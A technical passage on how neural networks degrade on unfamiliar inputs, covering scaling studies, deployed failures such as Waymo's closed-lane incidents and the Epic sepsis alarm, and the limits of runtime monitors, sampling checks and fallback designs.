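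Increasing model size has helped much less reliably with longer problems. In *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* (2022), models with 244 million to 64 billion weights learned to tell whether a string of 10 to 21 zeros and ones contained an even number of ones. Size had little effect on how well they handled longer strings. In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (2024), larger models trained on additions of up to 30 or 40 digits did better on longer additions with rotary position encoding, but worse with no position encoding. Among the recurrent models, larger ones needed longer training passages before they could handle texts beyond the trained length.

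Larger models didn't reliably generalise better in the in-context learning experiments, either. Goddard and colleagues found the same 120° threshold in models with two, three and ten layers. Raventós and colleagues found that making a small transformer larger raised the number of training tasks it needed to generalise, perhaps because a larger model can memorise more of them.

Chance differences between training runs complicate all of these comparisons. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes hundreds of training runs at each model size. Accuracy on longer additions varied widely between runs that differed only in their random seed, so comparing one small model with one large one can mislead.

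Comparisons of current commercial models are less controlled, because the models differ in training as well as size. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) measured how many repeated symbols 16 models could count. Claude Fable 5 counted almost perfectly up to 317 and then failed within a narrow range. Other models had very different limits, but their curves lined up when the researchers divided each length by the model's own limit. So a model that can count three times as far goes from success to failure over a range about three times as wide, although the drop looks equally steep on a logarithmic axis.

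*CodeWalk* (2026) found that accuracy fell gradually in two models and abruptly in a much smaller one. The models had to work out how the running time of a chain of programs grows with the size of the input. As the chain grew from one program to ten, Kimi K3's accuracy fell from 63.8% to 38.8%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 68.8% to 35.0%. The smaller model, Qwen3.5 9B, fell from 53.8% to 3.8% when the chain grew from one program to two. Almost all of its failures on longer chains were timeouts, so a larger budget might have changed the chain length at which its accuracy dropped, without any change to the model.

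## Failures recorded in deployed systems

Once a network is in use, nobody controls how far its inputs move from the training data. Records of failures show which conditions cause trouble, but they seldom count how often the same system worked under those conditions, so most can't be used to plot a degradation curve. Failures can also start outside the neural network. A driverless taxi service, for example, also relies on maps, other software and remote staff.

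### Driverless cars in closed freeway lanes

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several US cities. In 2026 its cars repeatedly drove into freeway lanes closed for construction. Waymo described the first 13 cases to the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports 11 more from the autumn.

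| Dates in 2026 | Entries into closed lanes | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | 6 | Temporary limits on freeway driving |
| 18 May | 7 | Further limits, then new software in June |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Software update on 6 November |
| 9 November | 3 | California ban and a nationwide halt to freeway rides |

In April, the cars did not recognise signs that closed the ramps. In May, they drove between the cones. Waymo told NHTSA that its software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. The difference matters for monitoring because a car that doesn't recognise a closure has no basis for a warning, while one that detects the cones but ranks them too low has the information it needs to give one. The report mentions no warning in either the April or the May incidents.

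The June software improved recognition of construction zones and slowed the cars when they detected a possible one. Freeway rides resumed that month, but by October the cars were entering construction zones again. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the November update was meant to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", yet three cars entered coned-off lanes days later. Much as with the Go program KataGo, fixing the known failures did not remove the wider weakness.

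California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the department said that the problem had returned after the earlier corrections and that a car had seemed to try to pass police who were holding back traffic. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) records that the company was still working on a remedy later that month and reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn closures.

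Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that three cars entered a closure near Burlingame on 5 November, the day before the software update. According to the recall, three cars entered a closure on 9 November, three days after the update. These may be separate events, or one date may be wrong.

For a single car the failure is abrupt, because the car either stays out of the closed lane or drives into it. The reports don't include the number of closures that cars handled correctly, so it is unknown whether the fleet's failure rate rises gradually as closures become more unusual. The failures were clustered, with 15 of the 24 entries happening on three days. Cars that run the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same closure, so ten cars passing one set of cones are more like one test repeated ten times than ten independent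 tests.

### How a low crash rate can coexist with such failures

Waymo's cars also crash much less often than human drivers. By June 2026 they had driven 271.3 million miles without a person at the wheel. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas.

An average over all driving can hide very poor performance in rare conditions, so this figure is consistent with the freeway failures. Suppose one mile in 10,000 passes an unusual closure, and the cars' injury crash rate there is 100 times the human average. That would add only 0.04 crashes per million miles, and the reduction would still be 81%. The autumn closures would not affect the crash rate, because nobody crashed. They also fall outside the comparison, which ends in June and uses human crash rates that exclude freeways.

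The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, independently checked the crash rate in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes that people would normally report to the police than human drivers did, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The first figure was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco.

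The researchers could not do the same for other companies, because only Waymo volunteered its mileage. US rules require companies to report crashes but not the miles they drive, and a crash rate can't be calculated without both. The researchers also had to clean the crash reports. After removing duplicates, they discarded about a quarter of the reported crashes, for example because the automation was off or no real crash had happened.

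### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to roughly 30% of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) states that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog. Cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion, and the company suspended its service.

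The cars coped well with the blackout at first. They did signal that they needed help, but too many did so at once. The Voice of San Francisco reports that the requests increasingly overloaded the remote staff as the blackout continued into the evening.

Simple queueing theory shows how a gradual rise in requests can cause an abrupt failure. Suppose the staff can answer 60 requests an hour and r requests arrive each hour. If requests arrive at random and take varying times to answer, the simplest model gives an average wait, including the answer itself, of

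60 / (60 − r) minutes.

| Requests per hour | Average time to get an answer |
|---|---|
| 30 | 2 minutes |
| 54 | 10 minutes |
| 59 | 60 minutes |
| 90 | No stable average; 30 more cars join the backlog every hour |

The numbers are invented, but any system of this kind has a break point where staff receive more requests than they can answer. The system can reach it even if no car drives any worse than before, so a test of one car at one dark junction could not find it.

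Overload may not be the whole explanation. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out cellular networks, so some cars may have lost contact with the remote staff altogether. Some robotaxis also blocked others. A commentary from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society points out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the remote staff handle each car separately.

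The size of the failure is just as hard to establish. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that over 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled. But only 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., so the larger figure may count repeated stops by the same car. If all 1,500 stops happened at dark signals, about 18% of attempts to cross one ended in a stall. That average for the whole day could combine a low rate in the afternoon with a very high one in the evening.

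Waymo, which had reasons to give a favourable account, acknowledged at a January hearing a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars obstructed emergency vehicles, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). SFCTA adds that one of them delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency workers 31 times. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that they waited on hold for 53 minutes in at least one case, so the people meant to deal with the failure were overloaded too.

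Waymo can now alert all its cars to a regional outage so that they don't need to request help at dark traffic lights, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). This should prevent the same backlog, but it also removes a human check, so any mistakes that the check used to catch could now go through.

### Cars that noticed the hazard and carried on

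A system can also detect a hazard and still respond badly. In April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. This would be a success if only flood detection were scored. Waymo's temporary remedy kept cars away from fast roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding, but did not change how they react to water.

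Some Waymo cars have also failed to wait for school buses. US drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and wait until they go off. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo cars that were stopped or stopping for a bus but then moved off while its lights were still flashing or its stop sign was still out. The cars had evidently responded to the bus, so they probably hadn't failed to recognise it. In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the software remedy had worked. Claims Journal reports that it did so because most of the violations under review happened after the remedy. School buses are common, so these mistakes may have had little to do with unfamiliar inputs.

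Another recall followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed a police officer's directions until something briefly hid the officer from view. This could be a combination failure if the car normally handles both hand signals and people who disappear behind an obstacle, but one collision isn't enough evidence of that.

### Tesla's driving software in poor visibility

Fog, dust and glare can each become gradually more severe. Tesla's Full Self-Driving software relies on cameras and requires a driver ready to take over, so a timely warning is especially valuable. In October 2024, the US regulator opened an investigation after four crashes in which cars using the software entered areas of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of the cars killed a pedestrian. The regulator sought to determine whether the software could detect poor visibility and respond appropriately.

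Those four crashes can't show whether the software's performance declined gradually or abruptly, because crash reports leave out the drives on which it worked in the same fog and those on which it failed but the driver took over in time. Even if performance declined gradually, the record could contain only sudden crashes. To measure the decline, an investigator would need to know how well the software detected obstacles at each level of visibility, and whether it warned the driver before its detection became unreliable.

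### Models that age

A model can also lose accuracy because the world changes while its weights stay the same. In a 2022 paper in *Scientific Reports*, Vela and colleagues trained four types of model on past data, using 32 datasets from healthcare operations, transport, finance and weather. They then measured how the models' errors changed with time since training. Performance got worse in 91% of the model-dataset combinations.

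Some models declined gradually, while others stayed accurate for a long time and then failed abruptly. Some models' errors also became more variable, so a model could still look acceptable on average while its results became less dependable. Different models sometimes degraded differently on the same data, so changes in the data alone did not determine the pattern.

Only one of the four model types was a neural network. The others were a linear model and two methods that combine many decision trees, so the 91% is not a failure rate for neural networks. The results also come from experiments on historical records rather than from models in live use, though they avoid the selective reporting that affects accident records.

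Time since training is a poor measure of how far a model's inputs have moved from its training data, because inputs don't change at a steady rate. A sudden drop in accuracy may only reflect a sudden change in the inputs, as when a hospital replaces all its scanners in one weekend. Anyone who plots a deployed model's accuracy over time should also track how its inputs have changed.

*Mind the Gap* (Lazaridou et al., 2021) reported a more gradual pattern in neural language models. The models predicted text less accurately as the gap between their training period and the date of the text grew. Making the models larger did not solve the problem, but updating them with newer text helped. Those models are small by current standards, and the study measured word prediction, so it does not show how often a current assistant would give an outdated answer.

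### A sepsis alarm in a new hospital

One of the best-documented losses of performance in medicine involves an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, which supplies many American hospitals with electronic records, built the alarm with a form of logistic regression, not a neural network. The case still shows how performance can drop when a hospital adopts a model that someone else has trained and tested.

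In a 2021 study in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Wong and colleagues tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They measured the chance that a random patient with sepsis received a higher score than a random patient without it, which would be 0.5 if the model were guessing. Epic had reported values of 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63. At the alert threshold they studied, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, even though it would have triggered an alert in 18% of all stays.

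The missed cases were silent failures, since a low score looks the same whether the patient is healthy or the model is wrong. It is less clear why the model performed worse at Michigan. Michigan's patients may have differed from those in Epic's data, but Wong and colleagues also defined sepsis differently from Epic. Part of the gap could therefore come from the definition and would have appeared even in the hospitals where Epic developed the model. There is only one result for each setting, so we can't tell whether performance fell gradually or abruptly between them.

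In April 2020, the same hospital switched off the alarm because the pandemic had changed its mix of patients and caused a surge of false alerts, as Finlayson and colleagues described in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2021. This failure was easy to notice because staff could see that there were too many alerts without checking any diagnosis. To find the cases the alarm had missed earlier, Wong and colleagues had to work out from the medical records which patients had had sepsis.

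## Monitors and fallbacks put to the test

A monitor should reveal failures like the missed sepsis cases while the system is in use. It is useful only if it raises alarms mostly when the network is wrong, and early enough for a person or a fallback system to respond.

### What monitors measure

The simplest monitor is a confidence threshold. For example, it might reject any answer for which the toucan classifier's confidence is below 80%. This takes almost no computation, but it cannot catch silent failures.

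A distance monitor measures how unusual the input is. It usually works with features, the numbers that a network calculates from an input before it chooses a label. The monitor first learns the average features μ of many familiar inputs and a matrix Σ that describes how the features vary. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a new input with features z is then

distance² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ).

This measures each difference relative to that feature's normal variation. If two unrelated features have standard deviations of 10 and 1, a difference of 5 adds 0.25 to the squared distance if it is in the first feature and 25 if it is in the second.

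A disagreement monitor compares the answers of several models. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes a version called D3M that needs only one network. The network's last layer gives a range of plausible scores for each input. D3M draws many alternative sets of answers from that range, finds the set that differs most from the network's usual answers, and records the share of answers that differ. It first does this for many batches of familiar inputs. In use, it raises an alarm if a new batch produces more disagreement than, say, 95% of the familiar batches.

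Outcome checks compare a sample of outputs with the correct answers. They measure errors directly, but someone has to supply the answers, which may arrive late. One of Nguyen and colleagues' test models predicts whether a hospital patient will die within 14 days, so nobody can confirm a prediction of survival until the 14 days have passed.

### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

Researchers usually test detectors of off-distribution inputs on a standard set of image collections, described in *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023). The classifier receives familiar pictures mixed with pictures that fit none of its labels. These unfamiliar pictures are called "near" if they resemble the familiar ones and "far" if they are plainly different, as close-ups of textures are.

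The table gives results from *AOE* (2026) for a confidence threshold and for AOE, a method that also trains the classifier to be less confident on pictures that fit none of its labels. "Ranked correctly" is the chance that the monitor rates a random unfamiliar picture as more suspicious than a random familiar one. Guessing would give 50%. "False alarms" is the share of familiar pictures that the monitor flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones.

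| Familiar pictures | Unfamiliar pictures | Ranked correctly, confidence | Ranked correctly, AOE | False alarms, confidence | False alarms, AOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 88.0% | 95.6% | 48.2% | 17.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 90.7% | 97.0% | 31.7% | 10.6% |
| 200 ImageNet categories | Near | 83.3% | 85.6% | 54.8% | 50.8% |
| 200 ImageNet categories | Far | 90.1% | 89.2% | 35.4% | 33.1% |

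The extra training helped a lot on CIFAR-10 but little on ImageNet. The CLIP-based method in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) shows a similar gap between near and far pictures, ranking 84% of pairs correctly for one near collection and 97% for textures.

When unfamiliar inputs are rare, most of a monitor's alarms can be false even if its ranking score is 86%. Suppose 100 of 10,000 pictures are unfamiliar and of the near kind. At AOE's false alarm rate on ImageNet, the monitor would catch 95 of them but also flag about 5,000 familiar pictures, so 98% of its alarms would be false. With a stricter threshold, it would raise fewer false alarms but miss more of the unfamiliar pictures.

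Better features can help more than a more elaborate monitor. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) applied the Mahalanobis distance to features from DINOv3, a general-purpose image model. On the near ImageNet pictures, correct rankings rose from 71% with a small version of DINOv3 to 89% with a large one, while a more complicated monitor went from 61% to 88%. The comparison with AOE is not quite fair, because DINOv3 was trained on a much larger image collection, which may have included pictures like the supposedly unfamiliar ones.

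Barkley and colleagues also built a gate for a language model, Qwen3-4B. It scores each request in about 5 milliseconds, before the model answers, and it ranked 90% of pairs correctly on a set of requests to a virtual assistant. A system could send the unfamiliar requests to a fallback, though the researchers did not test whether this would improve the answers.

A monitor that works on one network can fail on another. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2026) compared monitors on several ImageNet classifiers. Given pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar picture, a monitor called ASH-S correctly identified the unfamiliar one in 90% of pairs with ResNet-50 but only 23% with a vision transformer. ASH-S rescales a network's internal signals by a ratio that makes sense only if none of them is negative. This condition holds for ResNet-50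 but not for many newer designs, so anyone who replaces a network has to test its monitor again.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would miss some errors and raise some false alarms, because networks get some familiar inputs wrong and some unfamiliar ones right. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites studies in which methods tuned to recognise unfamiliar inputs were generally worse at detecting a model's own errors. Confidence monitors also measure whether the network is unsure which label to give, not whether the input is unlike its training data, according to *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025). A blurry image of a bird may be familiar but hard to label, while a teapot may look enough like a toucan to get a confident label.

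A study of tissue images shows that the size of a data shift can be a poor guide to the harm it does. In *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, Guan and Zhou (2026) used the model PathGen-CLIP, without further training, to find tumours in the Camelyon17 images. Images from three hospitals with the same type of scanner served as the reference, and the other two hospitals each used a different scanner. The researchers drew 20 batches of 5,000 images from each of these two hospitals and compared them with the reference images.

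| Measure | Hospital 4 | Hospital 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Shift on two common measures | About 25 times normal variation | About 25 times normal variation |
| Shift in Mahalanobis distance | About 130 times normal variation | About 270 times normal variation |
| Change in performance | −0.23 to −0.25 | +0.03 to +0.06 |
| Change in confidence index | −0.05 to −0.06 | +0.09 to +0.12 |

Performance here is the chance that the model gives a random tumour image a higher tumour probability than a random normal image. Both hospitals' images differed strongly from the reference, but only Hospital 4's substantially reduced performance. The harmless shift was the larger of the two by Mahalanobis distance. An alarm based on distance alone would have gone off at both hospitals.

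The confidence index did distinguish them. It is twice the average of |p − 0.5|, where p is the tumour probability, so it is 0 if every probability is 50% and 1 if every probability is 0% or 100%. At Hospital 4 the probabilities moved towards 50%, which lowered the index. This evidence is encouraging but thin, because batches from one hospital are not independent and the study effectively has only two cases. The index would also miss a shift that made the model wrong but confident.

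Some harmful shifts are hard to detect. *Understanding and Mitigating Representation Drift of Code Models under Software Distribution Shifts* (2026) reports that code models performed substantially worse under one kind of shift, but every monitor tested on classification tasks ranked fewer than 59% of pairs correctly.

Newer monitors are designed to respond only to harmful shifts. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) describes one for models that work on spreadsheet data. In two controlled tests, its detection score rose smoothly from chance level with no shift to 100% with a catastrophic shift. It mostly ignored small harmless shifts, but large harmless ones still triggered it. Nguyen and colleagues proved that another monitor, D3M, can flag harmful shifts and ignore harmless ones, but only under certain assumptions about the shift.

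### Three monitors for a landing aircraft

Monitors also reject correct answers. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) measured how many, using a network that finds the runway in pictures taken during landing. By a strict standard for the runway's position, the network was wrong on 20.2% of 2,212 synthetic images.

Three monitors were tested. The first checks whether the aircraft's position and tilt are within the operating limits that the designers declared. The second checks whether the image's brightness, saturation, complexity and number of edges are normal for the training images. The third checks whether the network's internal signals resemble those that accompanied correct detections.

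| Monitor | Errors let through | Correct answers rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operating limits | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Internal signals | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

The middle columns are shares of all images, and the last column is calculated from them. Together, the monitors roughly halved the errors let through, but they rejected 41% of the images. Rejecting 41% at random would have reduced the errors let through to 12.0%, so most of the improvement came from answering less often. Dario and colleagues conclude that their monitors reject too many correct answers for safety-critical use.

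They then distorted the images at three levels of severity. The table shows how the network and the monitor of image properties responded to two of the distortions.

| Distortion | Level | Network's errors | Images rejected | Errors let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | Small | 24.2% | 40.0% | 15.3% |
| Fog | Medium | 26.1% | 78.6% | 6.2% |
| Fog | Large | 29.3% | 94.7% | 1.2% |
| Frosted-glass blur | Small | 27.2% | 19.6% | 22.0% |
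| Frosted-glass blur | Medium | 38.6% | 19.4% | 32.7% |
| Frosted-glass blur | Large | 40.7% | 71.7% | 12.4% |

In fog, the network's error rate rose by only five percentage points, but the monitor went from rejecting 40% of images to almost all of them. Under frosted-glass blur, the error rate rose by 11 points between the small and medium levels, but the monitor's rejection rate did not rise. A monitor's performance may therefore degrade differently from the network's. The monitor of internal signals did worst when the network did. Under the strongest Gaussian noise, the network was wrong on 81.6% of images, and this monitor caught fewer than 6% of those errors.

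### Predicting the loss in advance

All of these monitors work only once the new inputs arrive. Baweja (2026), in *Anticipating the Optimism Gap*, tried to predict the loss in performance from familiar data alone. The study covers 13 detectors of interference with satellite navigation, such as jamming and fake signals, and four of the detectors were small neural networks. In a simulation, Baweja weakened the interference in four equal steps, which made it harder to detect. On the same 0-to-1 ranking measure as in the pathology study, the detectors' average loss was 0.002, 0.010, 0.019 and then 0.064, so performance declined slowly at first and then more steeply.

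The prediction used statistics such as how much a detector's scores for interference overlap with its scores for clean signals. It explained 47% of the variation in losses among detectors that were not used to fit it (R² = 0.47). Its typical error was 0.028, slightly more than the average loss of about 0.024. It might help an owner choose between detectors, but it gives only a rough idea of how much any one will lose.

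It did worse on real recordings. R² fell to 0.11 when the shift was from a stationary receiver to a moving one. For types of attack left out of the fitting, R² was −0.25, which is worse than always predicting the average.

Another set of recordings shows that a simulation can mislead. Stronger interference was easier to detect in the simulation. In these recordings, the detectors did worse as the fake signal became stronger, and at full power they did worse than guessing, because a strong fake looked healthier than the genuine signal.

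### How many outputs to check

Outcome checks avoid the gap between shift and harm, but small increases in error take many checks to notice. Suppose a network normally has 2% error, and its owner wants an 80% chance of noticing a rise to 4%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. The approximate number of outputs to check is

n = ( 1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁)) )² / (p₁ − p₀)²,

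where p₀ is the old error rate and p₁ the new one. The result is about 390. A rise to only 3% would take about 1,400.

A rise in the error rate to 60% shows up almost at once. An alarm that goes off when at least two of five checked outputs are wrong has a 91% chance of catching it, and only a 0.4% chance of a false alarm at the old error rate. But the errors may do damage before the alarm goes off. Suppose a network reads 1,000 scans a day and staff check ten of them.

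| Rise in error | Checks | Time to collect them | Extra errors by then | Extra errors if correct answers take 30 more days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | 390 | 39 days | 780 | 1,380 |
| 2% to 60% | 5 | Half a day | 290 | 17,690 |

The small rise does more damage when answers arrive immediately, because it goes unnoticed for longer, but the large rise is far worse when answers take 30 days. For a car, even the half-day would be too long, since a single error can kill someone.

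### Matching the design to the failure

Sampling works best against gradual decline, because the network makes relatively few errors while evidence accumulates. Checking for a trend across batches uses that evidence better than judging each batch separately. One method keeps a running score, with a minimum of zero, that rises by 0.971 for every wrong output and falls by 0.029 for every right one. The score tends to fall by 0.9 per 100 checks at 2% error and rise by 1.1 at 4%. An alarm goes off when the score passes a chosen limit.

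Sampling may catch an abrupt failure too late, so it is safer to set operating limits in advance. The abrupt classifier described at the start lost most of its accuracy between noise levels three and four. A limit at level three would leave no room for error in measuring the noise, so level two is better. The margin also has to allow for differences between training runs and for shifts that occur together, since a limit based on testing one shift at a time may be too high.

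An operating limit is useful only if the system can detect violations of it. Dario and colleagues included clear daylight among their limits, but their data had no record of the weather, so the monitor could check only the aircraft's position and tilt.

Silent failures call for a check that does not depend on the network, such as a different sensor or a person. Lohn notes that under the car industry's safety grades, two independent components with a B can together meet the requirements for the stricter grade D. If a camera and a radar each independently miss one obstacle in 1,000, both miss the same obstacle one time in a million. But if a tenth of the camera's misses happen in heavy spray that also blinds the radar, both miss at least one obstacle in 10,000, or 100 times as many.

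Where errors feed back into later inputs, limiting the number of steps between checks helps. The robot that makes an error in 0.1% of steps and never recovers averages 18.8 wrong steps in a 200-step task. If a checkpoint every 20 steps always put it back on course, the average would fall to 2.1. Regular checkpoints can still come too late to prevent a mistake. In Song and Cai's puzzle, the agent typically lost track of its situation only two steps before it tried something impossible. An action that nobody can undo therefore needs its own check immediately beforehand.

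### When stopping is not safe

Lohn objects that detecting unfamiliar inputs helps little if the system has no safe alternative. A car without a steering wheel must still decide whether to swerve or stay on course, however unfamiliar its inputs are. Lohn's other examples are a military system that has lost communications and a cyber defence that has to act faster than a person can.

The scoring rule that Kang and colleagues used for selective prediction, in which a system may decline to answer, shows when this objection applies. A right answer scores 1 point and a wrong one loses 4. If abstaining scores c points, answering is better whenever the chance of being right is above (4 + c)/5. That threshold is 80% when abstaining scores 0 and 40% when it scores −2. If abstaining loses 4 points, as much as an error, the system should always answer, so a warning makes no difference to its decision.

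Selective prediction worked well where abstaining carried no penalty. Kang and colleagues' reward-trained network beat an ordinary classifier on shifted inputs and stayed fairly close to a near-ideal policy on four image collections. The researchers calculated that policy using labelled examples from the shifted data, which the network did not have. On familiar images, the network, the classifier and the near-ideal policy all scored about the same, so the option to abstain did little harm there.

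For vehicles, a common reply to Lohn is the minimal-risk manoeuvre, in which the car slows down and stops in the safest place it can reach. This works in many situations where no human can take over. But the car must still perceive its surroundings well enough to get there, and a stopped car can itself be a hazard, as the San Francisco power cut showed. The manoeuvre also takes too long to help when the car has half a second to decide whether to swerve.

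The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), pairs a complex controller with a simple backup that engineers can verify thoroughly. The backup takes over while it can still keep the system safe. Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second and its brakes slow it by 5 metres per second each second. It needs 40 metres to stop, and a half-second delay adds another 10, so the backup must take over at least 50 metres before an obstacle. This rule does not depend on whether the input is unfamiliar or the network is confident, so it can also guard against silent failures. But it requires a reliable distance measurement. If that measurement comes from the same camera network, an obstacle that the network misses will not trigger the backup.

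American F-16 fighters have a system that uses a similar idea to avoid hitting the ground. In 2016 it pulled up a plane whose student pilot had passed out. It was taking over from a person, not a neural network, and it could compare the plane's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain, whereas a car that has to recognise a pedestrian has no such map.

Lohn suggests giving an unreliable camera less influence and relying more on other sensors, such as radar. The system then depends on fewer components, so this works only if the remaining ones are good enough and don't fail in the same conditions. Lohn concludes that where the network is the only option, certifiers have to estimate how often it will receive unfamiliar inputs and how well it will perform on them.
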